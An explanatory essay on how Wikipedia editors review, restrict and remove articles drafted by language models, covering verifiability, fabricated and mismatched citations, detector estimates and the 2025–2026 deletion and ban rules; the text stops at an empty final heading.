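# Human review of encyclopedia articles drafted by language models: what it requires and how it can be checked

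## How an online encyclopedia checks its text, and what changes when a model writes the draft

Wikipedia is an encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain, most of them under pseudonyms. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, volunteers have been able to have a language model (LLM), a program that generates text by predicting likely continuations, write their drafts. The volunteer reads the draft, changes whatever seems to need changing, and saves the page under their own account. Human review here means the work the volunteer does between receiving the draft and saving it. Readers may not be able to tell from the saved page whether that work was an afternoon in a library or thirty seconds of skimming.

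### How an article gets published and checked

In 2023 Wikipedia had over 61 million articles in 321 active languages, according to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a scholarly review of automated writing for the encyclopedia. Anyone can start an article or change one. Editors work on the text directly or argue about it on the article's "talk page". The software keeps a public edit history, which records every saved version with the account, the time and the changes. An editor who spots a mistake can fix it or restore an earlier version.

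On English Wikipedia, a new article usually goes live as soon as its creator saves it. Volunteers review it afterwards, working from a feed of new pages. They look first for serious problems such as attack pages, copyright violations and vandalism. For everything else, according to Wikipedia's new pages patrol page, a page that passes need not be perfect, "just not entirely unsuitable for inclusion". This standard requires much less than checking each sentence against its source.

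Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reviewed new articles not indexed on Google*, a 2026 ticket on the site where Wikipedia's engineers track faults, describes how the software tags a new article to keep it out of search engines until a patroller approves it or it turns 90 days old. Anyone who follows a link to the article can still read it. An editor created the article on the Nova Scotia Guard on 1 July 2025, for example, and a patroller reviewed it 67 days later, on 6 September. If nobody had reviewed it by the end of that month, the tag would have lapsed and the page would have become eligible for search results without review. Experienced article writers can obtain "autopatrolled" status, which makes the software count their new pages as reviewed from the start.

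There are few patrollers for the amount of text they have to check. MB, Novem Linguae and Kudpung (2022), all current or former coordinators of the patrol, wrote that 750 to 1,000 articles arrive each day. They credited a slight dip in the backlog that September to one reviewer, who had just returned from several months away with burnout.

Patrol is only the first check. Other editors correct and extend articles for years afterwards. They may start within minutes on a popular subject, but an article on an obscure beetle may wait much longer for a reader who knows enough to challenge it.

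### What the policies require

Wikipedia's essay on core content policies lists three: verifiability, no original research, and a neutral point of view.

Verifiability involves the most work for someone reviewing a draft. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, readers must be able to check that material comes from a reliable published source. An editor who knows a fact first-hand still has to find a published source for it. Whoever adds the text must cite a source that "directly supports" it, meaning that the source states the information explicitly. If the cited source does not support the claim, another editor can remove the claim or mark it with a "failed verification" tag. These rules apply to each statement separately, so an article can be checked claim by claim against its cited sources.

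Checking a claim can easily take more work than adding it. The policy allows sources behind paywalls, books that only a few libraries hold, and works in other languages. Once an editor has supplied a source in good faith, anyone who wants to remove the text has to explain what is wrong with it.

Wikipedia's no original research policy covers conclusions as well as facts. Editors must summarize a source without changing its meaning or going beyond it. They also may not combine A from one source with B from another to suggest C, which appears in neither. Wikipedia's *No original research/sandbox*, a practice copy of the policy's text, illustrates this with a sentence saying that the United Nations' stated aim is to maintain international peace, but there have been 160 wars since its creation. Even if each half has a good source, the word "but" implies that the United Nations has failed, and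 that claim needs its own source.

Neutrality means giving each significant view in the reliable sources space roughly in proportion to its prominence. An article with correct footnotes can still break this rule by what it emphasizes or leaves out.

### How a model's draft goes wrong

Wikipedia has long included machine-generated text. According to *Machines in the Margins*, the first Wikipedia bot (an automated editing program) created articles from US census results, and automatic generation accounts for over half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. One user has generated more than a million articles, of disputed quality, in the Egyptian Arabic edition. A bot like the census one inserts database entries into fixed sentences, so an editor can trace a wrong population figure to a bad table or a bad template.

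By default, a language model does not base each sentence on a particular source. It starts from a prompt and adds words that are likely to come next, given the patterns in its training text. Some products also search the web and attach links, but a link does not guarantee that the sentence before it came from the linked page. Wikipedia's information page on large language models gives an example from Google's Gemini. The prompt stated that greater-toothed pademelons can be seen in wildlife preserves in Queensland. Pademelons are small relatives of the kangaroo, but there is no greater-toothed species. Gemini's answer confirmed the statement and added that the animals are shy and nocturnal, details that an Australian Museum article gives about a real pademelon.

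Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, acknowledged to the news agency AFP in June 2026 that newer models fabricate less, but said the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

The crudest fault in a draft is an invented source, with a plausible title, author and web address for a work that does not exist. Volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup, which formed in 2023 to find and repair model-written text, found fake sources and made-up people in new submissions, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Wikipedia editors publish new guide to help readers detect entries* (2025). A reviewer can often catch fake sources quickly, because the link is dead or a search for the title finds nothing.

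A real source that does not support the claim is harder to catch than an invented one. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes a case from the cleanup project's files, the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. Its model-written paragraphs cited German and French works that existed but were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. A reviewer who only clicked the links would have seen two real publications, and one who could not read French or German might not have checked further.

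Matching claims to sources may now be the main weakness of model-written articles. Sage Ross is a longtime Wikipedia editor and chief technology officer of Wiki Education, which helps university classes write for Wikipedia. At a panel in September 2026, Ross granted that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources. But Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) quotes Ross as saying that AI "usually completely breaks down" when it has to match each statement to the work that supports it. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, told the same panel that whenever detection software flagged a student's text as AI-generated, he could find some way it failed verifiability. His experience covers only flagged text in his own courses, so he might never have noticed a draft that a student had repaired carefully.

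Unsupported synthesis is even harder to catch with a quick check. Because a model's output follows patterns across many texts, a draft can contain a conclusion that sounds familiar but appears in no single source. The footnotes around it may all be correct, so a reviewer has to know the sources well enough to notice that the conclusion isn't in them.

A model's draft can also be slanted in emphasis, so that it is neutral in tone but not in substance. Wikipedia's information page on language models treats this as a particular concern in biographies of living people. Its advice page on signs of AI writing describes a common form, in which claims about a subject's importance replace specific facts about it. For example, a draft might call a village school a lasting symbol of its community's commitment to learning but omit the date it opened. Checking the draft's claims against sources won't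 reveal the omission, because the draft makes no claim about the date.

### Two editors and one draft

Suppose a model drafts an article about a railway bridge, with twelve claims and six sources. Two editors, Marta and Joel, each receive the draft and save it unchanged.

Marta reads the draft twice, finds it clear, sees a footnote after every sentence, and saves it. Joel opens all six sources and finds the passage that supports each of the twelve claims. He confirms that 1911 is the year the bridge opened, not the year the railway ordered it. He looks for anything important the draft omits, decides the wording needs no changes, and saves it.

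Marta rubber-stamped the draft, meaning she approved it without the checks that would have exposed any errors. The article happens to be correct, but she would not have caught a wrong date. Joel did not type the sentences, but his work is active co-authorship, in which an editor chooses or reads the sources, decides how each claim should read, and can defend the result.

The two saves look alike in the edit history, where each shows the same text beside an account name and a time. A difference might appear if someone asked on the talk page where 1911 came from, because Joel could point to the passage and Marta would have to start reading to find it.

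### The lost signal of effort

Before language models, other editors could tell Marta from Joel a little better. They judged an unfamiliar contributor partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed knowledge of the subject. A skilled hoaxer could pass this test, but it was quick to apply, and passing it took work. Someone who wrote eight clear paragraphs about a beetle had probably read something about the beetle.

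Ross described the loss of this signal as the most significant change that generative AI has brought to Wikipedia. Ross told the September panel that models are so good at writing plausible text that the text no longer helps editors decide "how much trust to put in another person's writing". Tone no longer helps either. A publicist who wanted a flattering article about a client used to have to learn Wikipedia's flat, neutral style, but a model can now write in that style for any number of clients.

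In the first years, editors could often recognize model-written text by its style. The founders of the cleanup project started it because they kept seeing "unnatural writing" with clear signs of AI, according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. By October 2026, besides looking for stock phrases, the volunteers were going through edit histories and checking whether citations supported the claims, the project's co-founder Ellia Lebleu told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. These checks are slower, and volunteers could often skip them when the style was enough to identify the text.

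It also strains what the information page on language models calls Wikipedia's informal social contract, under which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others do not have to clean up after them. Patrollers could accept a low bar for new pages partly because the writer of a fluent article had usually read the sources. Autopatrolled status depends even more on that assumption, because editors earn it through a record of good articles and keep it if they switch from writing from sources to using a model.

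### How much model-written text there is

Estimates of how much Wikipedia text models write rely on AI detectors, classifiers that estimate whether a model wrote a text. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used detectors to estimate the share of new English articles that were AI-generated, and gives a lower bound of over 5%. Wiki Education ran 3,078 new articles from its own programs, going back to 2022, through the detector Pangram, which flagged 178 of them, just under 6% (*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*).

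More recent figures are higher. In an interview with *IEEE Spectrum* published on 21 October 2026, Lebleu said a detector flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts as AI-generated in late 2025, and 15 to 16% in early 2026. If the patrol's feed still runs at its 2022 rate, those shares would mean about 110 to 200 suspect articles a day. This estimate is rough because the percentages also cover unpublished drafts.

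The share of pages a detector flags can differ from the share that is model-written. If a fraction *p* of pages is model-written, and a detector catches a fraction *s* of those while wrongly flagging a fraction *f* of the human-written ones, it flags *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all pages. A hypothetical detector that catches 90% of model-written pages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 15.2% of all pages if the true share were 15%, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. It would still flag 2% if no pages were model-written.

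*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found this effect on the wider web. For the period before commercial language models, raw detector output gave a substantially higher share of AI-generated pages than an estimate corrected for detector error and the make-up of the sample. The corrected estimate for August 2026 was about one in four crawlable web pages, so Wikipedia's flagged share does not look unusual by comparison.

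The fall from 20% to 15 or 16% could mean that fewer people were submitting model-written text, or that more of them were rewording it until the detector missed it. The percentages also don't measure human review, since a detector would give Marta's and Joel's identical articles the same score.

Editors disagree about what to do with drafts written by models. Some would accept a draft once a human has properly reviewed it and taken responsibility for it. Others would keep model-written text out of articles no matter who has reviewed it, which is close to the rule English Wikipedia adopted in March 2026. Still others would judge only whether the text is accurate and supported by its sources, regardless of how it was written, and would leave much of that checking to machines.

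## The case for accepting drafts that a human has reviewed

Editors who would accept reviewed drafts start from the rule that whoever saves text to Wikipedia is responsible for it. In December 2025, Wikipedia's information page on large language models applied that rule to drafting tools, making an editor "fully responsible for their LLM-assisted edits". On this view, Joel has done what any Wikipedia writer must do, because he traced all twelve claims in the railway bridge article, and it matters little that a program wrote the sentences. If one of the claims turns out to be wrong, he is responsible for it, just as he would be if a research assistant had made the mistake.

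The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* (2025) cites Amy Bruckman, a professor who wrote the book *Should You Believe Wikipedia?* She thinks a language model can write content for Wikipedia, but only as a first draft, which becomes useful once humans have edited it and checked its sources. She calls unreviewed AI-generated content "a form of vandalism". *Wikipedia at 24* also quotes a more resigned argument that people will use the models whatever anyone tells them, so all Wikipedia can do is check the output.

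### Who would gain

Some people who could write a good article never start one. The University of Edinburgh describes editors who would use a model, with a human supervising, to get past the "activation energy" of the first couple of paragraphs. A local historian who has the relevant books may find it much easier to correct a bad opening than to write an opening from scratch.

People writing in a second language could also benefit. A researcher in Jakarta may read English well enough to judge whether a sentence matches its source, but write English that other editors would have to correct.

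Supporters hope that reviewed drafts will help small language editions most. The Tigrinya Wikipedia had 336 articles when *Machines in the Margins* counted them, while the English edition had almost seven million. Since 2023 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, has run its own machine translation service, MinT. According to the University of Edinburgh, MinT covers over 200 languages, including more than 70 that other services do not support. English Wikipedia lets editors use machine translation as long as a human corrects the result, and Edinburgh's translation students have published articles this way for years. Supporters can cite this as a precedent for accepting reviewed drafts. Two translation projects, WikiVault and the Open Knowledge Association, have relied on the same kind of human review.

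The benefit to small editions is still mostly unproven. *Machines in the Margins*, a review by Neal Reeves and Elena Simperl, covers 51 studies of automated writing, of which only 12 went beyond English and only three used more than two languages. Editors in many African languages also struggle to find published sources in those languages, so reviewers may have nothing to check a claim against. Reeves and Simperl warn that generated text could crowd out the few people who write in such a language and take away their choice of what to write about. Small editions also have the fewest people to notice when someone has reviewed a draft badly.

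### What the argument assumes

The argument for accepting reviewed drafts holds only if a competent editor can find a draft's faults, checking a draft takes less work than writing the article, and responsibility for the text gives the editor a reason to check it.

According to the version of Wikipedia's information page on large language models that stood just after the March 2026 ban, editors should have substantial experience of doing a task, or a harder one, without a model before they use one for it. Someone who has written twenty beetle articles from sources, for example, knows what a species description should contain. But the same page described editors who do good work unassisted and repeatedly make bad edits with a model "despite a sincere effort to contribute", so skill at writing may not carry over to checking. Interviews with 16 editors provide evidence about what competent review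 involves, and experiments that plant known errors in fluent drafts measure how many a reviewer catches.

A model produces a draft in seconds, but it may save less time than it seems to, because a reviewer who checks the draft properly still has to read the sources. Suppose the six sources for the bridge article take 90 minutes to read, the prose takes 40 minutes to write, and a model's version of it takes 15 minutes to correct. Writing the article then takes 130 minutes and reviewing the draft takes 105, so the model saves 25 minutes, about a fifth. Marta, who reads the draft twice but not the sources, might spend ten minutes and save two hours.

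The numbers are invented, and a reviewer may be able to go straight to the relevant passage where a writer would have read the whole book. But a reviewer who skips the rest won't notice what the draft leaves out. The time a model could save Joel is mostly reading time, and he still has to do that reading if the review is to be real. Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models nearly makes the same point. It cites research suggesting that at least half of models' responses are not fully supported by the online sources they cite, and it tells editors to read the sources and write the text themselves.

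The time editors take between receiving a draft and saving it is only indirect evidence about the cost premise, because an editor can leave a page open without working on it. The translation projects test whether responsibility leads people to check drafts, because their contributors knew that a human was supposed to review every one. Disclosures and review records are also evidence about that premise if they show work that the editor would otherwise have skipped.

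### Tools that draft with a human involved

Researchers were building article-writing systems long before ChatGPT, and the later ones allowed some human involvement. In 2024, Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University described STORM, which writes a Wikipedia-style article on a topic the user names. STORM searches existing articles on similar subjects for different angles on the topic. It then simulates conversations in which a writer with one of those angles questions an "expert", which answers from web search results. STORM turns the answers into an outline and writes the article section by section, with citations.

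Experienced Wikipedia editors compared STORM's articles with those from a simpler system that also searched the web and worked from an outline. The share they judged well organized was 25 percentage points higher for STORM. The editors also found that STORM carried over the slant of its web sources and connected unrelated facts. Its developers said the articles needed substantial editing before publication, and presented the system mainly as help with research and planning before writing.

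Co-STORM, which Yucheng Jiang and colleagues described later that year, involves the human earlier. The user watches several model-driven agents discuss the topic and can interrupt to steer them, while a mind map records what they have found. The system then writes a report. Someone who has steered the discussion probably knows more about the subject before the draft arrives, which should help them spot omissions, but they still haven't compared any of the draft's sentences with a source.

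Research on such tools provides little evidence about whether human review works. *Machines in the Margins* found that 44 of its 51 studies used automatic measures, mostly of how closely the generated text resembled some other text. In four, experienced or active Wikipedia editors evaluated the output. One study recorded how much participants had to change before they considered the text suitable for Wikipedia, which is close to measuring the effort of review. But those changes seem to have been mostly to style and language, so the study doesn't show how much effort checking the facts would have taken.

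The review's finding on attribution is less helpful to supporters of reviewed drafts. When Reeves and Simperl wrote, Wikipedia's policies required editors to attribute content to an AI only if no human oversaw the process. In one project, researchers generated Hindi articles about scientists by filling template sentences with facts from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. They saved the text from an anonymous account, and nothing marked it as machine-made even though a human had contributed very little. That system didn't use a language model, but Reeves and Simperl expected generative AI to make the problem worse. They suggested a message on each article's talk page stating what the AI contributed and how much.

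"A human was involved" can therefore describe Joel spending an afternoon with six sources or a researcher pressing a button. A rule for accepting reviewed drafts needs a way to distinguish these cases.

### The Wikimedia Foundation's strategy

In April 2025 the Foundation published a three-year AI strategy by Chris Albon and Leila Zia, who lead its work on machine learning and research. According to McKay's *Wikipedia Says It Will Use AI to Empower Editors, Not Replace Them*, the strategy takes a "human-centered approach" and uses AI to "remove technical barriers" for volunteers. Supporters of reviewed drafts can appeal to the same principle, that AI should do the tedious work and leave the judgment to people.

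The spending priorities support their case less. The Living Library, which reposted part of the announcement, lists four: automating tedious tasks for moderators and patrollers, making information easier for editors to find, translating and adapting common topics, and guiding newcomers. Only translation clearly has a machine produce article text for a human to correct. The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate and onboard newcomers* notes that the strategy doesn't rule out AI-generated content later, but puts the integrity of existing content first.

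In *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, the anthropologist Carwil Bjork-James (2026) attributes the choice partly to Wikipedia having few editors for its number of articles, which limits how much new generated text they could patrol and fact-check. The Foundation also wants Wikipedia to stand out as a human-made source when much other information is unreliable. The shortage of editors is the harder reason for supporters to answer. If every drafter reviewed as carefully as Joel, patrollers would have little extra to do, but the Foundation can't assume they will.

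### Attempts to write a rule

A 2023 proposal would have made this position policy on English Wikipedia, but it did not win consensus. The single-sentence policy would have required editors to check model output manually for accuracy, including any references, and to disclose that they had used a model and which one. Other editors could have removed, without discussion, any text that broke the rule.

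The wording shows how hard the rule is to write. Marta could say in good faith that she had checked her draft manually, because the sentence didn't require her to open the sources. Joel could have lost a fully verified article because he forgot to name the model.

By the end of 2025 editors had agreed on a few narrower rules. One lets administrators quickly delete some new pages as "LLM-generated pages without human review". As Bjork-James quotes it, the rule covers pages with signs that "any reasonable human review" would have removed: remarks addressed to the chatbot's user, implausible references to works that don't exist, or nonsensical citations. These are only the most obvious failures of review, and an editor could delete them in two minutes without opening a source. The page would then no longer qualify for deletion under this rule.

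According to Willison (2025), a separate Wikipedia guideline on writing articles with large language models took effect on 24 November 2025. Its two sentences said that models can be useful tools but "are not good at creating entirely new Wikipedia articles", and that editors should not use them to generate new articles "from scratch". The guideline didn't specify whether a draft based on an editor's own notes counted as "from scratch", whether careful review made a difference, or what applied to new paragraphs in an existing article. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors saw it as a placeholder.

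The advice of that period didn't settle the matter either. In December, Wikipedia's information page on large language models told editors to scrutinize model output rigorously. But it also told them to avoid publishing original content from a model, and to prefer alternatives even to model text that someone had heavily edited. An editor could read the page as allowing such text under certain conditions or as advising against it altogether.

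On 2 January 2026, Bjork-James described a very long formal discussion about replacing the placeholder with a somewhat stronger guideline. Some participants wanted to enforce the existing content rules whether or not AI was involved, while others wanted to limit or ban mass model-written content. Participants friendlier to AI repeatedly warned that restrictions would threaten harmless grammar checks, and their opponents struggled to find even a minimum list of forbidden uses that could win consensus. Bjork-James expected the text to change once more before it passed.

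Editors eventually adopted a stricter rule. According to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026), the administrator Chaotic Enby said the earlier proposals had failed because contributors agreed that the rules should change but not on how, and found each version too vague or too rigid. A rule to "review carefully" still allows Marta's kind of review, and one that lists every required step can punish a good editor who works in a different order. A ban on generated text avoids the need to define review.

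The March 2026 rule still accepts human-reviewed output for two narrower uses. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models lets editors ask a model to refine their own writing and accept some of its suggestions "after human review", provided the model adds no content of its own. For translation, editors must know both languages well enough to catch errors, according to Tech Newsday. In both cases the editor can compare the output with an existing text, either their own paragraph or the foreign article, while a reviewer of a newly generated article has to gather material for comparison from the sources. Barkeep49, an influential editor who supported the rule, told Adair that it "still recognizes that large language models have utility".

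### Why responsibility may not lead to checking

The most serious objection to this position is that editors are held responsible only after someone finds an error, but they have to do the checking before they save the page. At that point, responsibility can motivate them only through conscience or fear of being caught.

Fear of being held to account may be a weak motive for checking. Let *c* be the effort of checking a draft, *p* the chance that it contains an error the check would find, *q* the chance that another editor later finds the error and holds the first editor to account, and *L* the penalty the first editor would then suffer. An editor who cared only about their own interests would check when *pqL* > *c*. If half of all drafts contain such an error and editors are held to account for one error in ten, *L* has to be more than twenty times *c*. For a 90-minute check, the penalty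 would have to feel worse than losing 30 hours. A newcomer with a week-old pseudonymous account has little to lose. An editor with autopatrolled status has more to lose, but their new pages skip patrol, so *q* is probably lower.

Most volunteers aren't this calculating, and many would check because they care about the encyclopedia. But an editor who cares can still wrongly believe they have checked enough. Wikipedia's information page on large language models describes a user who "maybe did a spot check for accuracy", saw no problems, and is now "biased to accept the output as provided". Such an editor would sincerely accept responsibility for the draft and still publish the error.

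Supporters reply that Wikipedia has never required proof of checking before publication. Anyone can write a careless article by hand, and editors respond by correcting it and restricting people who keep causing trouble. The version of the information page from just after the ban described a sanction for this problem, under which an editor who repeatedly fails to use a model properly can lose permission to use one but still edit unaided. Bruckman argues that volunteers can fight bad AI text with the methods they already use against vandalism.

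The comparison with vandalism is weak. Bots often undo vandalism within seconds because it is easy to recognize, whereas a sentence with a wrong date and a real footnote looks like any other. A second volunteer has to do the check that the first one skipped to find the error. Careless writing by hand is a better comparison, although it usually requires some reading and saving a model's draft doesn't.

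Supporters argue more convincingly that the objection also applies to a ban. A ban takes effect only after an editor saves the text, and only if someone recognizes it as model-written. Joel would probably obey a ban and Marta might not, so Wikipedia could lose its careful reviewers of drafts and keep some of the careless ones.

Supporters could also accept that responsibility isn't enough and ask editors to show that they reviewed the draft. By June 2026 the information page had dropped the sentence about full responsibility and placed the burden of demonstrating compliance on anyone who adds or restores text known to be model-written. Wiki Education also didn't rely only on its new editors' sense of responsibility. Its staff spot-checked their work from the launch of ChatGPT, mainly to see whether the citations were real, as it recounts in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*.

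## The case for keeping model-written text out

Wiki Education can spot-check its new editors because it knows who they are and has staff to do it. Wikipedia would have to ask volunteers to spot-check strangers. Editors who want to keep model-written text out argue from this difference. They can accept that Joel's bridge article is sound and still object to a rule that leaves others to find out whether he checked it.

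### Who pays when nobody reviews a draft

Marta spends ten minutes on her draft of the bridge article. A volunteer who doubts it needs about 90 minutes to read the six sources and perhaps 15 more to correct the text. If Marta saves ten such articles in an afternoon, she creates more than 17 hours of work for other people. Writing one of these articles from scratch takes 130 minutes on the same invented figures, so a volunteer who checks and corrects one does most of an author's work, on a subject Marta picked. A volunteer who doubts Joel's article also needs 90 minutes to read its sources, because the saved page doesn't show that he checked them.

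404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* opens with an editor's argument that quick generation of bogus text is a problem unless volunteers can delete it "just as quickly". Wikipedia's ordinary deletion process is slow by design, normally requiring a seven-day discussion that ends in consensus. According to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, Lebleu, the cleanup project's co-founder, called the volume of quickly generated false information an "existential threat" to such procedures.

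Software agents could widen the gap further. In early March 2026, a suspected bot named TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited other pages. Lebleu told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a human editor could, even one using a model. Wiki Education reports that Ross, discussing publicists at the September panel, said chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, so even obscure articles have become targets for manipulation. A false sentence on a page that few people read can reach many more people through a chatbot's answer.

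If an encyclopedia bans model-written text, a volunteer who doubts a passage about a bridge has to establish only that a model wrote it, rather than check each of its twelve claims. Sometimes she can do that by asking the person who posted it. Often, though, the origin of a text is no easier to establish than its accuracy, and then the ban saves her no work.

### August 2025: deleting pages that nobody had read

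English Wikipedia began with a rule about human review rather than origin. Its speedy deletion criterion G15, which dates from August 2025, lets administrators skip the usual week of discussion when deleting model-written pages that no human has reviewed.

As of December 2025, the criterion relied on three signs, which Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing describes as the most objective and least contestable available. The first is a chatbot's remark to its user, such as "Here is your article about…". The rule's drafters reasoned that anyone who left such a line in had not even proofread the page. The other two are references to works that don't exist and citations unrelated to the subject, such as a paper on a beetle species in an article on computer science.

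According to 林's description of the rule, by October 2026 the signs also included odd technical markup. Editors had to rule out innocent causes such as typing errors and dead links, and neither one bad citation nor a high score from an AI detector was enough to settle the matter. The page's creator could contest the nomination with a button on the page, and after a deletion could go to the administrator or ask for a formal review.

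*How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* reports that volunteers look for overused dashes, "moreover", and promotional words such as "breathtaking", but that Wikipedia's speedy deletion page rules out using these signs as the "sole basis" for concluding that a model wrote an article.

To apply G15, an administrator therefore needs evidence that no human read the text with any care, as well as evidence that a model was involved. A wrong date cited to the right book is not evidence of missing review. Lebleu called the criterion a "band-aid" for the most obvious cases. By June 2026 Wikipedia's information page on large language models described G15's conditions as "fairly technical" and seldom applicable.

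The short guideline of November 2025 filled part of the gap by telling editors not to generate new articles "from scratch". The policy page *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* explained how the guideline fitted with G15 and stated that anyone who added model text anywhere on the site was expected to review it reasonably. Joel could not have created the bridge article from a generated draft that winter, but he could apparently have added three generated paragraphs to an existing article if he had checked them. For most model-written text, English Wikipedia still relied on review by the person who saved it.

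### March 2026: a rule about origin

According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, reports to administrators about language models kept increasing over the following months, and editors were overwhelmed. On 20 March 2026, editors adopted a replacement that Lebleu had proposed. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles* and Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* both give the vote as 40 to 2, though Information Age took its figure from 404 Media. Adair's report mentions more than 40 participants and overwhelming support. The vote was lopsided, but the voters were a few dozen of the site's most engaged editors, who may not have much in common with the people who paste in drafts.

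Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using a model "to generate or rewrite article content", on the grounds that such text "often" violates the core content policies. The prohibition applies even to model-written text that complies with those policies.

One of the two exceptions covers translation from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance. Translators are supposed to know the language, remove anything the model invented and check the original article's sources, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

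The other exception covers an editor's own writing. In the first days after the vote, editors could ask a model for "refinements". The version Information Age quoted shortly afterwards allowed only "basic copyedits", which the June information page defines narrowly. A model may correct spelling, punctuation and formatting, and occasionally remove a redundant phrase or split an overlong sentence. Anything that needs fundamental rephrasing counts as rewriting, which remains prohibited. Joel could have a model fix the commas in his paragraph on the bridge's foundations, but not rewrite the paragraph.

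Under the ban, editors may still ask a model for an outline or a critique, or have it look for places where an article's summary box contradicts its text, as long as they evaluate the suggestions and do the writing themselves. The information page also excludes raw model output from draft space, where editors prepare articles before publication.

Supporters liked the rule's simplicity. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, told Adair that editors had long frowned on model text and that it was good to make this official. Barkeep49 gave a different kind of reason, saying it matters to Wikipedians "that our content be written by humans". Review cannot satisfy someone who holds that view for its own sake. They would reject Joel's article even if every volunteer on the site had confirmed it, because a model wrote the sentences.

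German Wikipedia had adopted rules a month earlier, in February 2026, that expressly forbid articles generated with language models, heise online reports. Almost two-thirds of voters supported the rules, a much closer margin than in the English vote. The rules make exceptions for machine translation, using AI to find errors, and using it purely for research. Spanish Wikipedia also prohibits creating or expanding articles with a model, according to Tech Newsday, but without the same structured allowances for editing and translation.

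### Presumptive removal

The March guideline applies to text, but volunteers often discover the problem by noticing one bad article and then looking at what else its author has saved. If there are 200 other articles, checking them at 90 minutes each would take 300 hours.

By early June 2026, following a request for comment (a formal community discussion), English Wikipedia had a guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. It lets volunteers assume that a series of someone's contributions breaks the rules and undo those edits without reviewing each one. Wikipedia has a similar practice for editors with a history of copying text in violation of copyright.

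The editor's situation has to meet at least one of these conditions:

- An administrator has blocked the editor for AI use, even if the block covers only part of the site.
- The editor is inactive, with no more than five article edits in the last 30 days.
- The editor discloses using AI and consents to the clean-up.
- Editors at a noticeboard, a public page for discussing problem cases, have agreed that presumptive removal is appropriate.

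If a block is still active, volunteers must give the blocked editor time to appeal, usually about a week, and wait for any appeal to finish before removing the editor's contributions. They may remove only contributions that match, in timing and pattern, edits that other volunteers have found very likely to be AI-generated, so they must work out when the editor began using a model. Contributions from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 are very unlikely to qualify.

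Inactivity is on the list even though it has no bearing on whether someone used a model. It wouldn't justify removing anything on its own, since the pattern of edits still has to match. It is probably included because an editor who has left won't answer questions or repair the articles. But it also means that the person best placed to defend the text may not be there when someone removes it.

Volunteers who remove text should link to the guideline and to a discussion that justifies the removal, and invite others to restore the material. To have a whole article deleted, they first confirm that its creator is the only significant contributor, then place a notice on the page. If the notice is still there after five days, an uninvolved administrator checks the conditions and deletes the article.

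Anyone can stop or reverse the removal process, but they must first review the content and its sources closely. This may mean confirming that each source is reliable and supports its claim, deciding whether the material belongs in the article, and rewriting for tone or copyright. The person who restores text takes responsibility for all of it and must win consensus if others still object. After a deletion, they can ask for the article back on condition that they do this work soon afterwards. Someone who repeatedly restores text that breaks the rules is likely to face sanctions.

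Suppose volunteers remove Marta's ten articles without checking them first, and Joel wants to keep the one on the bridge. He can restore it after reading its six sources. Someone else still has to do the reading Marta skipped, but only someone who wants the article enough to do it. Almost nothing is lost if the other nine stay deleted.

### How the burden of proof moved

| Rule | What the person removing text must show | What the person keeping it must show |
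|---|---|---|
| Verifiability policy | That a claim lacks a source, or that there is something wrong with the one given | That a reliable source directly supports the claim |
| G15, August 2025 | Signs that no human reasonably reviewed the page | That the signs have an innocent cause |
| March 2026 guideline, as the June information page explains it | That a model wrote the text, with certainty or close to it | That the text complies with the content policies |
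| Presumptive removal, 2026 | That the editor's situation and pattern of edits meet the conditions | That they have reviewed the text and all its sources |

The decisive change from G15 to the June information page is that editors no longer have to identify a specific false or unsourced statement before acting, once they are reasonably certain that a model wrote the text. Someone may try to show that the text is sound, but others are "liable" to dispute it. According to the page, demanding that critics list the faults could be a wasted effort.

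The page explains norms but is not policy, and it carries a notice that it may reflect varying levels of consensus. It also acknowledges that the ban isn't strictly necessary, since editors could reach the same result by applying the content policies directly. The ban saves editors work because they need only argue that a model wrote the text.

Whether the presumption is fair depends partly on how often model text is wrong. The information page argues that even a draft that is 90% good and 10% false would be a huge problem for an encyclopedia. If each of the bridge article's twelve claims independently had a 10% chance of being false, the chance of an entirely correct article would be 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 28%. A volunteer who removed such articles unread would usually remove at least one error. At a 2% error rate, about 78% of the articles would have no false claims, so the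 volunteer would mostly remove correct ones. The presumption gets harder to defend on these grounds as models improve, though the calculation ignores slant and omissions, and true claims cited to the wrong source still fail verification.

It also depends on knowing the text's origin, and a footnote on the information page says that "very often" editors don't. Its example of near certainty is an editor who has created many articles and, when asked, says they are AI-generated. Without such an admission, a volunteer may have to open the sources instead.

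### Review under the ban

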